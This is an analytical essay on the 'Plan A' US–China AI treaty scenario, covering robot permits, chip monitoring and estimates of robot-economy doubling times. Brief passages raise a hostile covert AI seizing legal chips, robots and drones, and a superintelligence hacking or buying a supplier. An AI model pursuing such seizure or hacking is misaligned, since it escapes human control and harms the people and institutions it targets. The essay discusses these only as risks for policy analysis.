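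*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the treaty as "basically just an arms control deal", and like many such deals it relies on threats. America puts data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily bomb them, and China puts its own in Canada, within easy reach of America. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the chips the other has added, which AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo explains why this is needed in an 80,000 Hours interview, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). After several years of growth under the treaty, a new race to superintelligence might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so it would go faster than the race the treaty had stopped.

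### The limit on robots

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, quotes the scenario's rules for robots. The countries in the deal confine AI-enabled industry to monitored special economic zones and let their production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. Companies need a permit for each robot, and by 2032 each permit costs about $200,000.

A treaty that covered only AI would leave several dangers. One country's economy could outgrow the other's until that country could crush its rival, as in Alexander's example of unequal growth. Somebody could also use advanced medical technology to make biological weapons in an unmonitored factory, which is another reason *Introducing Plan A* gives for the zones. And if the deal broke down and each side destroyed the other's data centres, a country with enough robots could undo the limits on chips by quickly rebuilding its chip factories.

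The limit is loose, because fourfold growth a year means doubling every six months. If the 80 million is the number of robots in use, America had 20 million a year earlier and has since added 60 million, or five million a month. If it is a year's production, America makes nearly seven million a month. The zones in *AI 2027* would reach either rate during 2031 if they started from a million a month at the end of 2028 and doubled output every year. The treaty therefore puts robot production only about a year behind a world that has had superintelligence since 2027.

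Growth this fast couldn't last through the decade. If the American limit kept quadrupling every year, it would reach 1.3 trillion robots in 2039, or nearly 4,000 per person. Rodriguez and Cox describe a tighter limit, in which countries trade computing permits to keep the economy from more than doubling each year. If the number of robots also doubled every year from 2032, America would have about 10 billion in 2039, or 30 per person.

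The price of a permit shows how much companies value an additional robot. If a robot costs $10,000 to make and its permit costs $200,000, the buyer must expect the robot to be worth at least $210,000. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts an even higher permit price. High permit prices also create a large incentive to cheat. At $200,000 per permit, a hidden factory making 100,000 robots a year would avoid $20 billion a year in fees.

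### Inspecting chips and inspecting robots

AI chips are fairly easy to track because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips by checking sales records and looking for the high power demand of data centres. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

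Robots are harder to track, since many more companies can make motors, gears and metal frames. Confining industry to zones helps, because inspectors can watch a limited number of sites rather than a whole country. But the governments would still have to agree on what counts as a robot. *AI 2027* counts driverless vehicles and assembly-line machines as robots. Leaving out small attack drones would exempt one of the most important weapons from the treaty. If they were included, the permit for each one would cost hundreds of times as much as a cheap drone does today, and armed forces would demand an exemption.

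A country could also hide some chips and secretly train a better AI. AI Futures Project considers a covert project with the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, and expects it to need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. One commenter on the scenario worries that, because the treaty allows a huge robot economy, such an AI could plan to seize some of the legal chips, robots and drones. If the world had dismantled its chip industry instead, a secret project would have to build its own robots and drones, and other countries would probably notice and bomb them.

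Someone on the AI Futures Project side replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage under *Plan A*, but might give it a large one if nobody else had advanced AI. This is a good answer if the danger is being outsmarted, but it doesn't address the commenter's point that *Plan A* leaves far more machines for a hostile AI to capture.

### What the limits mean for armed forces

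The robot limit can stop either side from suddenly pulling ahead. If both countries' robot numbers grow at the same permitted rate, the ratio between them stays the same, and a few months' lead in AI doesn't produce a larger army. The limit still allows large armies. If 2 percent of America's 80 million robots could fight, they would outnumber its active-duty troops.

The countries would still have to agree on the starting ratio, and *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that this would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Suppose China had five times as many robots as America, as in Dean's story. Limits based on existing numbers would preserve that lead. Limits based on population would reduce it to about four to one, and equal limits would remove it. America could offer to give up its lead in AI if China gave up some of its lead in robots, but each would be surrendering its main advantage.

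*Plan A by AI 2040* suggests leaving robots out of the main treaty for a year or two, because at first there would be too few of them to rebuild chip factories quickly. Leaving them out would make the first deal easier to sign, but it would also give both countries a reason to build as many robots as possible before the second negotiation, especially if they expected limits based on how many robots already existed.

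A breakdown of the treaty in 2035 could be much more dangerous than one in 2030. If America's limit doubled each year from 2032, the country would have 640 million robots by 2035, along with AI as good as top experts. Converting that economy to weapons production would take much less time than converting today's car factories. So the treaty delays superintelligence, but it could shorten the conversion once superintelligence arrives.

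The plan provides for bombing the robots or having them self-destruct if the deal fails, but *Plan A by AI 2040* questions how reliable these measures would be. Unlike data centres, robots can be moved, so a government preparing to break the treaty could take them out of the zones first. The self-destruct system might also be an enemy's most valuable hacking target in the country.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out a problem with the threat to destroy chips. China could gain by triggering the destruction if its economy depended less on chips than America's did. America would have reason to worry about this if China also had more factories, although robots that rely on data centres would also lose much of their ability.

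The same critic argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles, whereas the only sign of a dangerous advance in AI might be a disagreement among experts. In one such dispute in the story, the American president and Xi Jinping shout, threaten and bargain over the phone until they agree on a ban. The critic asks whether the plan is for "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of the scenario's authors replies that the team debated how formal to make the rules, still prefers its choice, and would gladly adopt a better procedure. He or she also argues that even without a better procedure, openness and deterrence would improve on the present situation.

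### Arming without a deal

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises four alternatives that the AI Futures Project briefly describes. In Plan B, America sabotages rival AI projects to gain time. In Plan C, it uses up its lead working on safety, roughly as in *AI 2027*. Plan D is a race to superintelligence, and Plan S is an almost complete shutdown of AI development.

Plans B, C and D all point towards a military build-up, because the rival has good reason to fear falling behind and no treaty limits its robots. Plan B looks the most likely to start a war early, because an attack on data centres could begin one before either country had many new weapons. In Dean's story, sabotage leads to a blockade and raids. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo includes a third world war among the five main dangers of racing to superintelligence.

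Plan S, the shutdown option, would slow the build-up most because it would withhold the AI needed to run a robot economy. AI Futures Project takes it seriously, and one author accepts that it "might even be better than Plan A". The main reason for preferring Plan A is that a shutdown would probably break down eventually and the race would resume.

### A world economy 200 times as large

*Plan A* would slow AI down but still allow rapid economic growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The scenario's economic model has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, and a footnote adds that output would grow more without the limits on AI and robots. As a reader of AI Futures Project's announcement noticed, the footnote gives the increase as "200x orders of magnitude", which is a mistake because the next sentence has average wealth rising about 200 times.

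Growing 200-fold in ten years takes 7.6 doublings, or one about every 16 months. Rodriguez and Cox describe growth as "roughly doubling every year", which slightly overstates the rate. The table compares the figures by applying each growth rate for a full decade.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 32 months | 14 times | Low guess in *Plan A by AI 2040* |
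| 60 percent | 18 months | 110 times | High guess in *Plan A by AI 2040* |
| 70 percent | 16 months | 200 times | World economy in the scenario |
| 82 percent | 14 months | 400 times | American economy from 2033 |
| 100 percent | 12 months | About 1,000 times | Limit of one doubling a year |

The scenario's figures can be consistent with each other if growth starts more slowly. America grows by a little over 80 percent a year from 2033 to 2039, which compounds to about 66-fold growth. If the whole world grew at the same rate, it would also need to triple its output in the previous three years to match the scenario's figures. Growth of 20, 50 and then 75 percent would be enough, though that is extraordinary for years in which AI is still worse than top experts.

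Much of the 200-fold increase would have to come from more valuable products, including computing, rather than from more material, so it should not be read as 200 times as much steel or as many missiles. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and 200 times that would be 4,000 terawatts, or more than 2 percent of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The payments to citizens show how much dollar figures depend on the choice of prices. In *Introducing Plan A*, each American receives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The payments rise 64-fold in two years while the economy grows little more than threefold, because they are tied to computing power, which grows much faster than the rest of the economy. For military purposes, robots per month and tons of explosive are safer measures than GDP.

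### Whether AI Futures Project has changed its mind about speed

*Plan A* can't show how fast superintelligence would convert factories, because superintelligence arrives only at the end. Its robot figures still suggest that AI Futures Project hasn't become more cautious about production growth since *AI 2027*. If permits are the limit on production in 2032, output would grow more than fourfold a year without them, even though AI hasn't yet caught up with top experts. In *AI 2027*, robot production grows that fast only around the arrival of superintelligence.

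That comparison is limited because robot makers in *Plan A* have until 2032 to expand, so they start from a much bigger industry than the car plants of 2028. Some readers also expect robots to spread sooner than the scenario does. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* gives 2031 as the median date for a large shock to employment if governments don't regulate robots, and thinks a limit in 2032 would come too late to prevent it.

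### Doubts about the economics

Pethokoukis (2026) argues in *Superintelligence soon* that one plainly absurd premise is reason enough to treat a whole scenario as absurd. He objects to the economic premise. He writes that the economic argument "isn't great" even for a reader who accepts the technology, so he doubts the policies that rest on it.

Pethokoukis's rule is too harsh, because a treaty can be useful even if the growth forecast behind it is wrong. If robot production grew by only 50 percent a year, the limit wouldn't restrict anyone and permits would cost almost nothing. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* also finds the projections too optimistic but says the plan could survive much slower growth. Pethokoukis's political objection is stronger. The plan relies on growth to pay people who lose their jobs, and in the scenario only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.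 If robots took the jobs without making the country nearly as rich, voters might turn against the deal.

A commenter on the scenario objects that its physical growth depends on three things going right together. Investors have to keep paying for data centres until AI earns enough to justify them. Shortages of electricity, memory chips and factory equipment can't hold up computing for years. And robots have to become reliable enough to build and run power plants, mines and factories without constant human help.

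In a reply, the AI Futures Project accepts that investment could collapse but thinks it won't, because companies are close to automating AI research and much office work. It agrees that shortages already slow growth, but doesn't think they slow it enough to rule out the scenario's growth rates. On robots, it argues that the assumptions support each other, because AI that can nearly automate AI research can probably also make robots that build and run mines and power plants.

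Linking the assumptions makes it more likely that all of them are true. If three independent assumptions each had a 70 percent chance of being true, all three would be true only 34 percent of the time. If they were always true or false together, the chance would be 70 percent. But linked assumptions can also fail together, since a collapse in AI investment would cut spending on chips, power and robots at the same time. Another commenter notes that the largest cloud companies spent $148 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's revenue in May was running at $47 billion a year.

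AI could also automate research without solving robotics. It can run millions of software experiments overnight, but a robot that has to work in a mine for a year needs close to a year of testing. In the interview, Kokotajlo points out that deep learning has overcome every supposed barrier within a couple of years, though most of that record comes from software.

A commenter with long experience of industrial sites doubts the schedule for this reason. The commenter writes that even folding sheet metal is an extremely hard problem for machine learning, and that a factory has many such jobs, each with its own experts. Permits and material deliveries would take years even in a very fast build-out. The commenter expects a major robotics company founded today to mature around 2040. As a comparison, the commenter cites SpaceX, which was founded in 2002 and is only now selling shares to the public,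 and software companies that became household names a decade sooner.

SpaceX is a poor measure of industrial speed, since it was launching rockets long before it planned to sell shares. The point about factory work is harder to answer. Kokotajlo replied to similar doubts about *AI 2027* that his estimate started from wartime production, when governments overrode the usual causes of delay. *Plan A* describes a peacetime economy with inspectors, permits and restricted zones. A company there wouldn't have the authority of a wartime government, even though profits of $200,000 a robot would be a powerful incentive.

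### Whether the two governments could do it

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt *Plan A* or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Even if governments did adopt it, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He has already revised his estimate of the chance of adoption, Lawfare reports.

China may not want the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts America's lead in AI models at about eight months but notes that China leads in humanoid and industrial robots, batteries, electricity and machine tools. With those advantages, China might think it could catch up without accepting foreign inspectors. The AI Futures Project side concedes in its reply that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but adds that it would give America more reason to want a deal.

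*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* doubts that either government could carry out its side of the treaty. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure, but bad at opening military-linked work to outside auditors. America has stronger courts and private experts, but less power to direct industry quickly. The robot limits would require both countries to direct industry and admit outside auditors, in zones whose factories could also make weapons.

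## Two estimates of how fast a robot economy could double

*Plan A* would let robot production quadruple every year. Two estimates of how fast robots could multiply without a treaty roughly agree that an industrial economy with today's technology and no need for human labour would double about once a year. At that rate, the *Plan A* limit would restrict growth mainly in the early years, while robot makers could still expand by taking over factories that make other things.

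Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought made the first estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* (May 2025), which they call a rough research note. Damon Binder, a trained physicist who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made the second. His *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) is a plain-language account of results from his more technical series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

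The two estimates aren't independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting one of their methods, Binder thanks Davidson for comments, and both estimates use US government figures for the value of factories and machines. If those figures are misleading, both estimates will probably be wrong in the same direction.

### What AI could get out of human workers

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to have three stages. At first AI can outthink people but has few good robots, so it directs human workers. Then robots replace the workers, and AI-run factories make more robots and factories. In the last stage, tiny machines (nanotechnology) assemble almost anything that physics allows.

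The first stage works much like the zones in *AI 2027*, where AI guides workers through phones and cameras. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains to estimate how much output would rise.

| Source of the gain | Reason | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Better individual work | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | About 2 |
| Better-run firms | The top firms are about three times as productive as the average | About 3 |
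| More manual workers | People whose office jobs AI has taken move to physical work | About 2 |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to about 10. They think this tenfold gain in physical output could come within a few years, before robots have replaced many people.

Each factor is open to challenge. The first comes from studies in which performance follows a bell curve, and one critic objected that the best workers might be many times better than average. The usual answer is that such extremes are rare in manual jobs and more common in elite office work. The third factor looks too high for the world as a whole, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers.

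The factor of three for better-run firms is the most doubtful. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses official US data in which a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than an average plant in its industry. He thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad plants, since the rest comes from things like location, pricing and measurement error. Davidson and Hadshar look at a more exceptional group of firms, but even allowing for that, the difference between the two estimates is large.

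Producing ten times as much would also take far more steel, electricity and machine time. By Binder's figures, running all American equipment every hour of the week would let it reproduce only a little more than twice as fast as it could at today's hours. AI-directed workers might well double output quickly, but a tenfold increase would probably have to wait until new factories are built.

### Two routes to a doubling time of a year

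Once robots do the physical work, the useful measure is how long the stock of robots and other machinery takes to double. Davidson and Hadshar have in mind a group of factories that can together make everything they contain, not a single robot that builds a copy of itself. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years.

Their preferred method is to estimate how long factories take to make new equipment worth as much as the factories themselves. A factory worth $1 billion that makes $1 billion of new equipment a year could double in a year. American manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value (the essay misprints both figures as billions), which implies a doubling time of about two years.

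Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of labour, both of which would lengthen the doubling time. But automated factories can run through the night, and they guess that better management by AI would shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a year or less, but it would have stayed near two years without the guess about management.

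Their other method starts from the value of the work a robot could do. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

Five months is too low, because the $100,000 covers only the rent of a factory that already exists. Firms normally spread the cost of a factory over about ten years, but an economy that doubles in one year has to recover it about ten times as fast. If the economy doubles in two years, the factory part of the cost rises fivefold. Even if factories made up the whole $100,000, the cost would be $500,000, which the robot would nearly cover by doing $480,000 worth of work in two years. So doubling in two years is affordable. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in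 weeks, when they now take one or two years.

Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the price of a robot. This again gives about a year or less, though they trust this method less than the first. Their main text gives a doubling time of around a year, but their appendix concludes with "a few years". They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

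### Wright's law and doublings in weeks

For growth to accelerate beyond one doubling a year, robots have to become easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar rely on Wright's law, the observation that costs fall by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. If C₀ is the cost when cumulative output is Q₀, and the cost halves after every k doublings, then

C = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−1/k).

They reason that if a robot takes half as much effort to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Their estimate then depends heavily on k. In the studies they cite, k is between 1 and 2.5 for hardware industries, between 1 and 10 for chemicals, between 2 and 10 for energy, and about 3 for the whole economy. Computer chips are an exception, at 0.2. For robots, they use a range of 1 to 5.

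The table starts from a one-year doubling time and halves it after every k doublings.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost (k) | Fall in cost per doubling | Time until a doubling takes about three weeks | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 2 years | 16 times |
| 3 | 21 percent | 5½ years | About 4,000 times |
| 5 | 13 percent | 9½ years | About a million times |

A robot economy might run short of energy long before it had grown a million times. Davidson and Hadshar put the limit at 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or about 10,000 terawatts. That is about 500 times what the world uses now, so an economy whose energy use grew with its output would reach the limit after nine doublings. By then, each doubling would take six weeks if k is 3, or more than three months if k is 5.

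Davidson and Hadshar's own calculation allows much shorter doubling times because it starts from the humanoid robots built by 2025, which numbered fewer than 100,000. They assume each robot will run on 100 watts, like a human body, so the number of robots could grow a billionfold. With k at 5, doubling would eventually take a few days. With k at 1, it would take less than a second, which is impossible for a real factory. They accept that mines, power stations and buildings may improve more slowly than robots and hold back the rest of the economy.

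They use biology to set a more believable limit. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build an economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats can double in about six weeks. From this they conclude that days or weeks is about as fast as a robot economy could double. Some readers thought this too cautious, since evolution didn't select for the fastest possible doubling time and a superintelligence might beat it. But fruit flies find their food ready-made, while a robot economy has to mine and refine its materials.

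### Binder's method in an economy with two industries

Binder works from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel America would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could rearm.

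A made-up economy that needs no workers and has two industries, steel and machines, shows how the tables can give a growth rate. In a year, one machine can either make four tons of steel or turn two tons of steel into one new machine. With 150 machines, the economy grows fastest if 50 of them make 200 tons of steel and the other 100 turn it into 100 new machines. One machine in fifteen wears out each year, so ten of the new machines are replacements and 90 are additions. The stock therefore grows at a rate of 60 percent a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the stock doubles in about 14 months.

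Growth depends on how machines are divided between the industries. With 75 in each, the economy would make 300 tons of steel, use only 150, and build 75 new machines instead of 100.

Labour matters even more. If every machine needed a human operator and the economy had only 150 people, making a 151st machine would be pointless because no one could operate it. If a robot could operate each machine instead, and making a robot took a tenth as much work as making a machine, growth would fall only from 60 percent to about 54 percent.

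Binder does the same calculation for 398 American industries. Let x be the list of their outputs. A records the materials each industry uses up, D the equipment it has to replace each year, and K the equipment it needs for each dollar of annual output. If the economy reinvests everything and grows at rate g, then

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the mix of industries that gives the largest possible growth rate, g. With free labour and today's working hours, Binder gets a g of 0.61 a year, or a doubling time of 1.1 years. He then adds complications one at a time, and the table gives the doubling time in years for each step.

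| Assumptions, added in turn | Today's hours | Emergency, with all plants staffed day and night | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder thinks a robot economy would fall somewhere between the last two columns. Data from 18 rich countries give broadly similar results, with a free-labour average of 1.3 years. He found no reliable figures for China but expects it to do somewhat better, because its industry uses more labour and less equipment.

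Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot can replace about four full-time workers and pay for itself in six weeks, compared with Davidson and Hadshar's five months. The difference hardly affects the result, because robots make up only 1.4 percent of output in his fastest-growing economy. Construction makes up nearly 20 percent and machinery 17 percent, up from about 5 and 1 percent today. But he understates how much it matters if robots and chips cost ten times as much. In his own table, that lengthens the doubling time at today's hours from 1.2 years to 2.1.

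Binder's main estimate assumes no new technology. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* he also estimates that doubling would take four to eight months if companies chose methods that suit cheap labour, such as leaving out offices and driver's cabs or building lighter machines that wear out sooner.

Some methods that suit cheap labour are old. Binder runs his calculation on American tables from earlier decades and finds that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947. A steel mill of that era might have employed fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it needed much less machinery per ton of steel.

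This is a problem for the argument from Wright's law. Costs fell a great deal over those seventy years, yet the rate at which the economy's equipment could reproduce itself halved, because companies were mainly trying to save labour. Past cost reductions are therefore a poor guide to how fast a robot economy would speed up. Once labour was nearly free, engineers would have a strong incentive to economise on machinery instead, and progress might be rapid. But the learning rates in Davidson and Hadshar's table don't measure that kind of progress.

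### Why the first doubling takes longest

An annual doubling time applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and houses and too few machine-tool makers. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest way to shift today's economy to that mix without lowering anyone's living standards.

He uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size, and finds that it can't double in the first two years after full automation, even if people reinvest everything they can. With realistic delays, the first doubling takes about four years and the next takes roughly half as long. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, a total that the zones in *AI 2027* would reach in about two years.

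Repurposing even an unrealistically high share of existing buildings and machines makes energy production double only a few months sooner, because people still need most of what they provide. Davidson and Hadshar expect reusing existing factories to help more, but they are considering robots, which can multiply quickly while they are a small part of industry. Binder's machinery and metal industries also double within months. A government that wanted drones would care more about those industries than about total electricity, so the slow first doubling is less of an obstacle to rearmament than to general prosperity.

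In a simplified version of the model, starting with a far smaller investment delays the doubling of the economy by only about seven years. The economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13 percent of national output into a self-reproducing robot industry, and in about twelve if they put in 0.1 percent.

### Materials, building time, regulation and customers

Both estimates assume that AI can do every job, including awkward manual ones. They describe what is physically possible if people choose to keep investing, but they treat the obstacles to growth differently.

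| Obstacle | Davidson and Hadshar | Binder |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Left out; substitutes and better mining should cope | Costlier mining and a gradual move away from oil |
| Building time | A rough allowance for the cost of hurrying | One month for equipment, six for structures |
| Regulation | Left out, though people may choose to go slower | No allowance in the model; delays growth but is hard to sustain |
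| Demand | Strong incentives to keep growing | Several rates of saving |
| New technology | Growth rate doubles after one to five doublings | None in the main estimate |

Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even much more expensive ore slows growth only slightly. Copper is the main concern, because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, and doubling the economy's equipment means mining about as much again. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though the motors and cables are bulkier.

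Oil is harder to replace. Binder estimates that building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. With solar power and batteries, the economy would double in about a year and a half. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that this estimate allowed for only four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed that four hours isn't enough and that batteries can be expensive, so doubling would probably take longer with the technology he assumed.

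Energy also limits how fast a robot economy can double. A solar panel takes about a year to produce the energy used to make it, and an economy powered by such panels can't grow much faster than they replace that energy. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a flimsy solar grid that would last one year instead of 25 and produce the energy used to make it in about ten days. After including the factories that build it, he finds that the grid could double in ten days to a month. This gives Davidson and Hadshar's "weeks" some support from engineering rather than biology. But the design needs a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar panels do.

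Building time matters more the faster the economy grows. Suppose machines could reproduce at rate a, but each new one takes a time τ to install. The economy then grows at a rate g that satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ).

A six-month delay lengthens an economy's doubling time from one year to 16 months, or from one month to three and a half months. So no matter how good the robots are, the monthly doublings in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* would require factories and mines to be built in weeks.

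Binder bases his building times on the best current practice, such as Tesla's Shanghai factory, which was built in 168 days. He leaves out the long waiting lists for gas turbines and transformers because they reflect a shortage of production capacity, not the time it takes to make the equipment. That is reasonable for a long-run calculation, but a country trying to rearm in the first year or two would still face those waits.

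One reader argued that advanced computer chips would delay growth, because the chip industry is very complex and takes years to expand. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, and that the people building it could make up for long waits by expanding chip production more. He admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail, and that his tables might not show a bottleneck within a broader industry. He also assumes that AI needs about as much computing power as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times as much, growth could be much slower for a while.

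Binder doubts that a ban on the robots would last, because a country that allowed them would be far richer within a few years. He argues that if one American state bans them, investors will go to another, and if America bans them, China may not. He expects the slow adoption of new technology to add a few years of delay at most. His faster estimate, of four to eight months, assumes no regulatory delay.

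Another reader asked, if the economy doubles every month, "who is buying a car every other day?" Somebody answered that arms races and grand ideological projects can absorb any amount of output. The questioner thought those were special cases, not the natural course of an economy. Binder points out that giving everybody in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. The objection matters little for military scenarios, because they describe an arms race.

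Economists disagree about the general argument. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed economic models of advanced AI, find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if AI never did any research. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links, meaning essential tasks that improve slowly, would restrain this growth. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone could move to that task, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This argument works for tasks that people can learn quickly, but less well for tasks such as repairing chip-making machines, which few people know how to do.

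The person who reposted Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, liked Binder's work but thought it showed that an industrial explosion is possible and showed very little about how likely one is. That criticism is fair, because Binder describes his result as a claim about what follows if machines can do all the work, and he gives no probability that they will.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

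In an essay for Forethought, Davidson asks whether a country that led in AI could outgrow the rest of the world without fighting, relying on accelerating growth to widen its early lead until it produced more than 99 percent of the world's output.

Trade is the first obstacle. America produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output, which America and its allies already have. America alone might get there through its lead in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold while everyone else's stayed the same, its share would rise from 25 to about 73 percent. But Britain's rise took generations, and even at its peak it produced only about a tenth of the world's output.

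No country can make everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leader might accept that, or decouple gradually, if it expected its output to double at least once a year afterwards. This usefully corrects Binder's model, which treats America as a closed economy that can already make all its own equipment. America would first have to learn to make equipment it now imports, such as Dutch lithography machines.

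Davidson finds a third objection the most convincing: other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside America. In his example, American AI tells German workers how to build robots with German machines. The robots would then be in Germany, where engineers could study them and the government could tax them. To prevent this, America would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

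Davidson doesn't think the risk of a later split would stop a single country from leaving others behind, because its government can prevent its own regions from breaking away. The worry is that if 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the rest, so nobody should want to start.

An *AI 2027* author disputed the point about copying in an exchange with Davidson about the Forethought essay. The author argued that if AI sped up the leader's progress a hundredfold, human engineers elsewhere couldn't copy its products before they became obsolete. Davidson answered that the other countries would have AI too. The author replied that AI six months behind would be hopelessly outclassed during an intelligence explosion. Davidson largely accepted this, but added that once software progress slowed, the other countries would get AI that was about as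 good, and could still catch up if the industrial explosion had years left.

The dispute therefore depends on doubling times. The two agreed that the leader would win if it had more than half of the world's useful physical capital by the time the others caught up in AI. A country that starts with a quarter, while everyone else stands still, needs about 1.6 doublings to reach half. At one doubling a year, that takes 19 months. With a six-month lead, the country would have to double its capital about every four months. The *AI 2027* author suggested that even Israel might manage it, but a country with 5 percent of the world's capital would have to double it every six weeks. Davidson said it was hard to know whether doubling times would fall below three months so soon. His one-year estimate and Binder's are both much longer than that.

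The leader would also need help from companies such as ASML. Davidson thought ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits, since it could wait six months and make a deal with the leader's rival. The *AI 2027* author expected a superintelligence to get round this by buying the company, hacking it or hiring away its staff. That might secure the designs, but ASML's machines would still take time to build.

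### Whether authoritarian states would have an advantage

In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in the industrial explosion. They ask whether such a state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance, which is roughly what China does in the slow branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*.

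An authoritarian government may have an advantage because it can make its people save more. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives an example in which two equal countries can each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first is twice as large as the second after two years.

The advantage is much smaller at the start. In Binder's model of the transition, with a half-year building delay, energy production takes 4.1 years to double if people save 70 percent of national income. Saving more doesn't help, because the machine-tool and metal industries can't expand any faster. Doubling takes 4.3 years at a savings rate of 50 percent and 5.3 years at 30 percent. A democracy that saved half its income, as it might in a war, would take only a couple of months longer than a dictatorship to complete the first doubling. If it kept saving 30 percent, it would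 take over a year longer.

Authoritarian governments may also find it easier to override planning rules and to stop companies from selling valuable technology abroad. One reader of the podcast page suggested that large-scale coordination could outweigh an early lead in AGI if building the factories took a long time. Another doubted that AI could replace prices, which reveal what people want and what they would accept in return. Losing that information would matter less when the government is the main customer and wants drones than over a decade, when a planned economy could build many unneeded factories.

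Democracies can use some of the same methods. They rationed goods and directed industry in the Second World War, and Davidson thinks America and its allies might jointly withhold their AI from authoritarian countries, extending the existing controls on chips. An authoritarian advantage therefore seems most likely if democracies carry on as in peacetime while their rivals mobilise.

### Output and hard power

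Binder argues that military strength rests on industrial capacity, and that an automated economy could outproduce its rivals in everything from artillery shells to drones. Its arms factories would need no workers, and its military would need fewer and fewer soldiers. A small country with enough raw materials could have more firepower than a much larger one that still depended on people. Binder also worries that governments that needed their citizens less would ignore them, as some rulers who rely on oil revenue already do.

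He adds that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles annually means four times the production. That holds once both countries' economies are doubling annually. In his own model of the transition, energy production doesn't double in the first two years, so a leader would have much less than a fourfold advantage in energy when its rival began to automate. It might have a larger advantage in machinery, which grows sooner.

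Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Countries have typically doubled their output about every 30 years, so an economy that has doubled once more than its rival has had the equivalent of 30 extra years of growth. But a larger economy does not necessarily have more advanced technology. America's economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, or three doublings, yet British weapons are not 90 years behind American ones.

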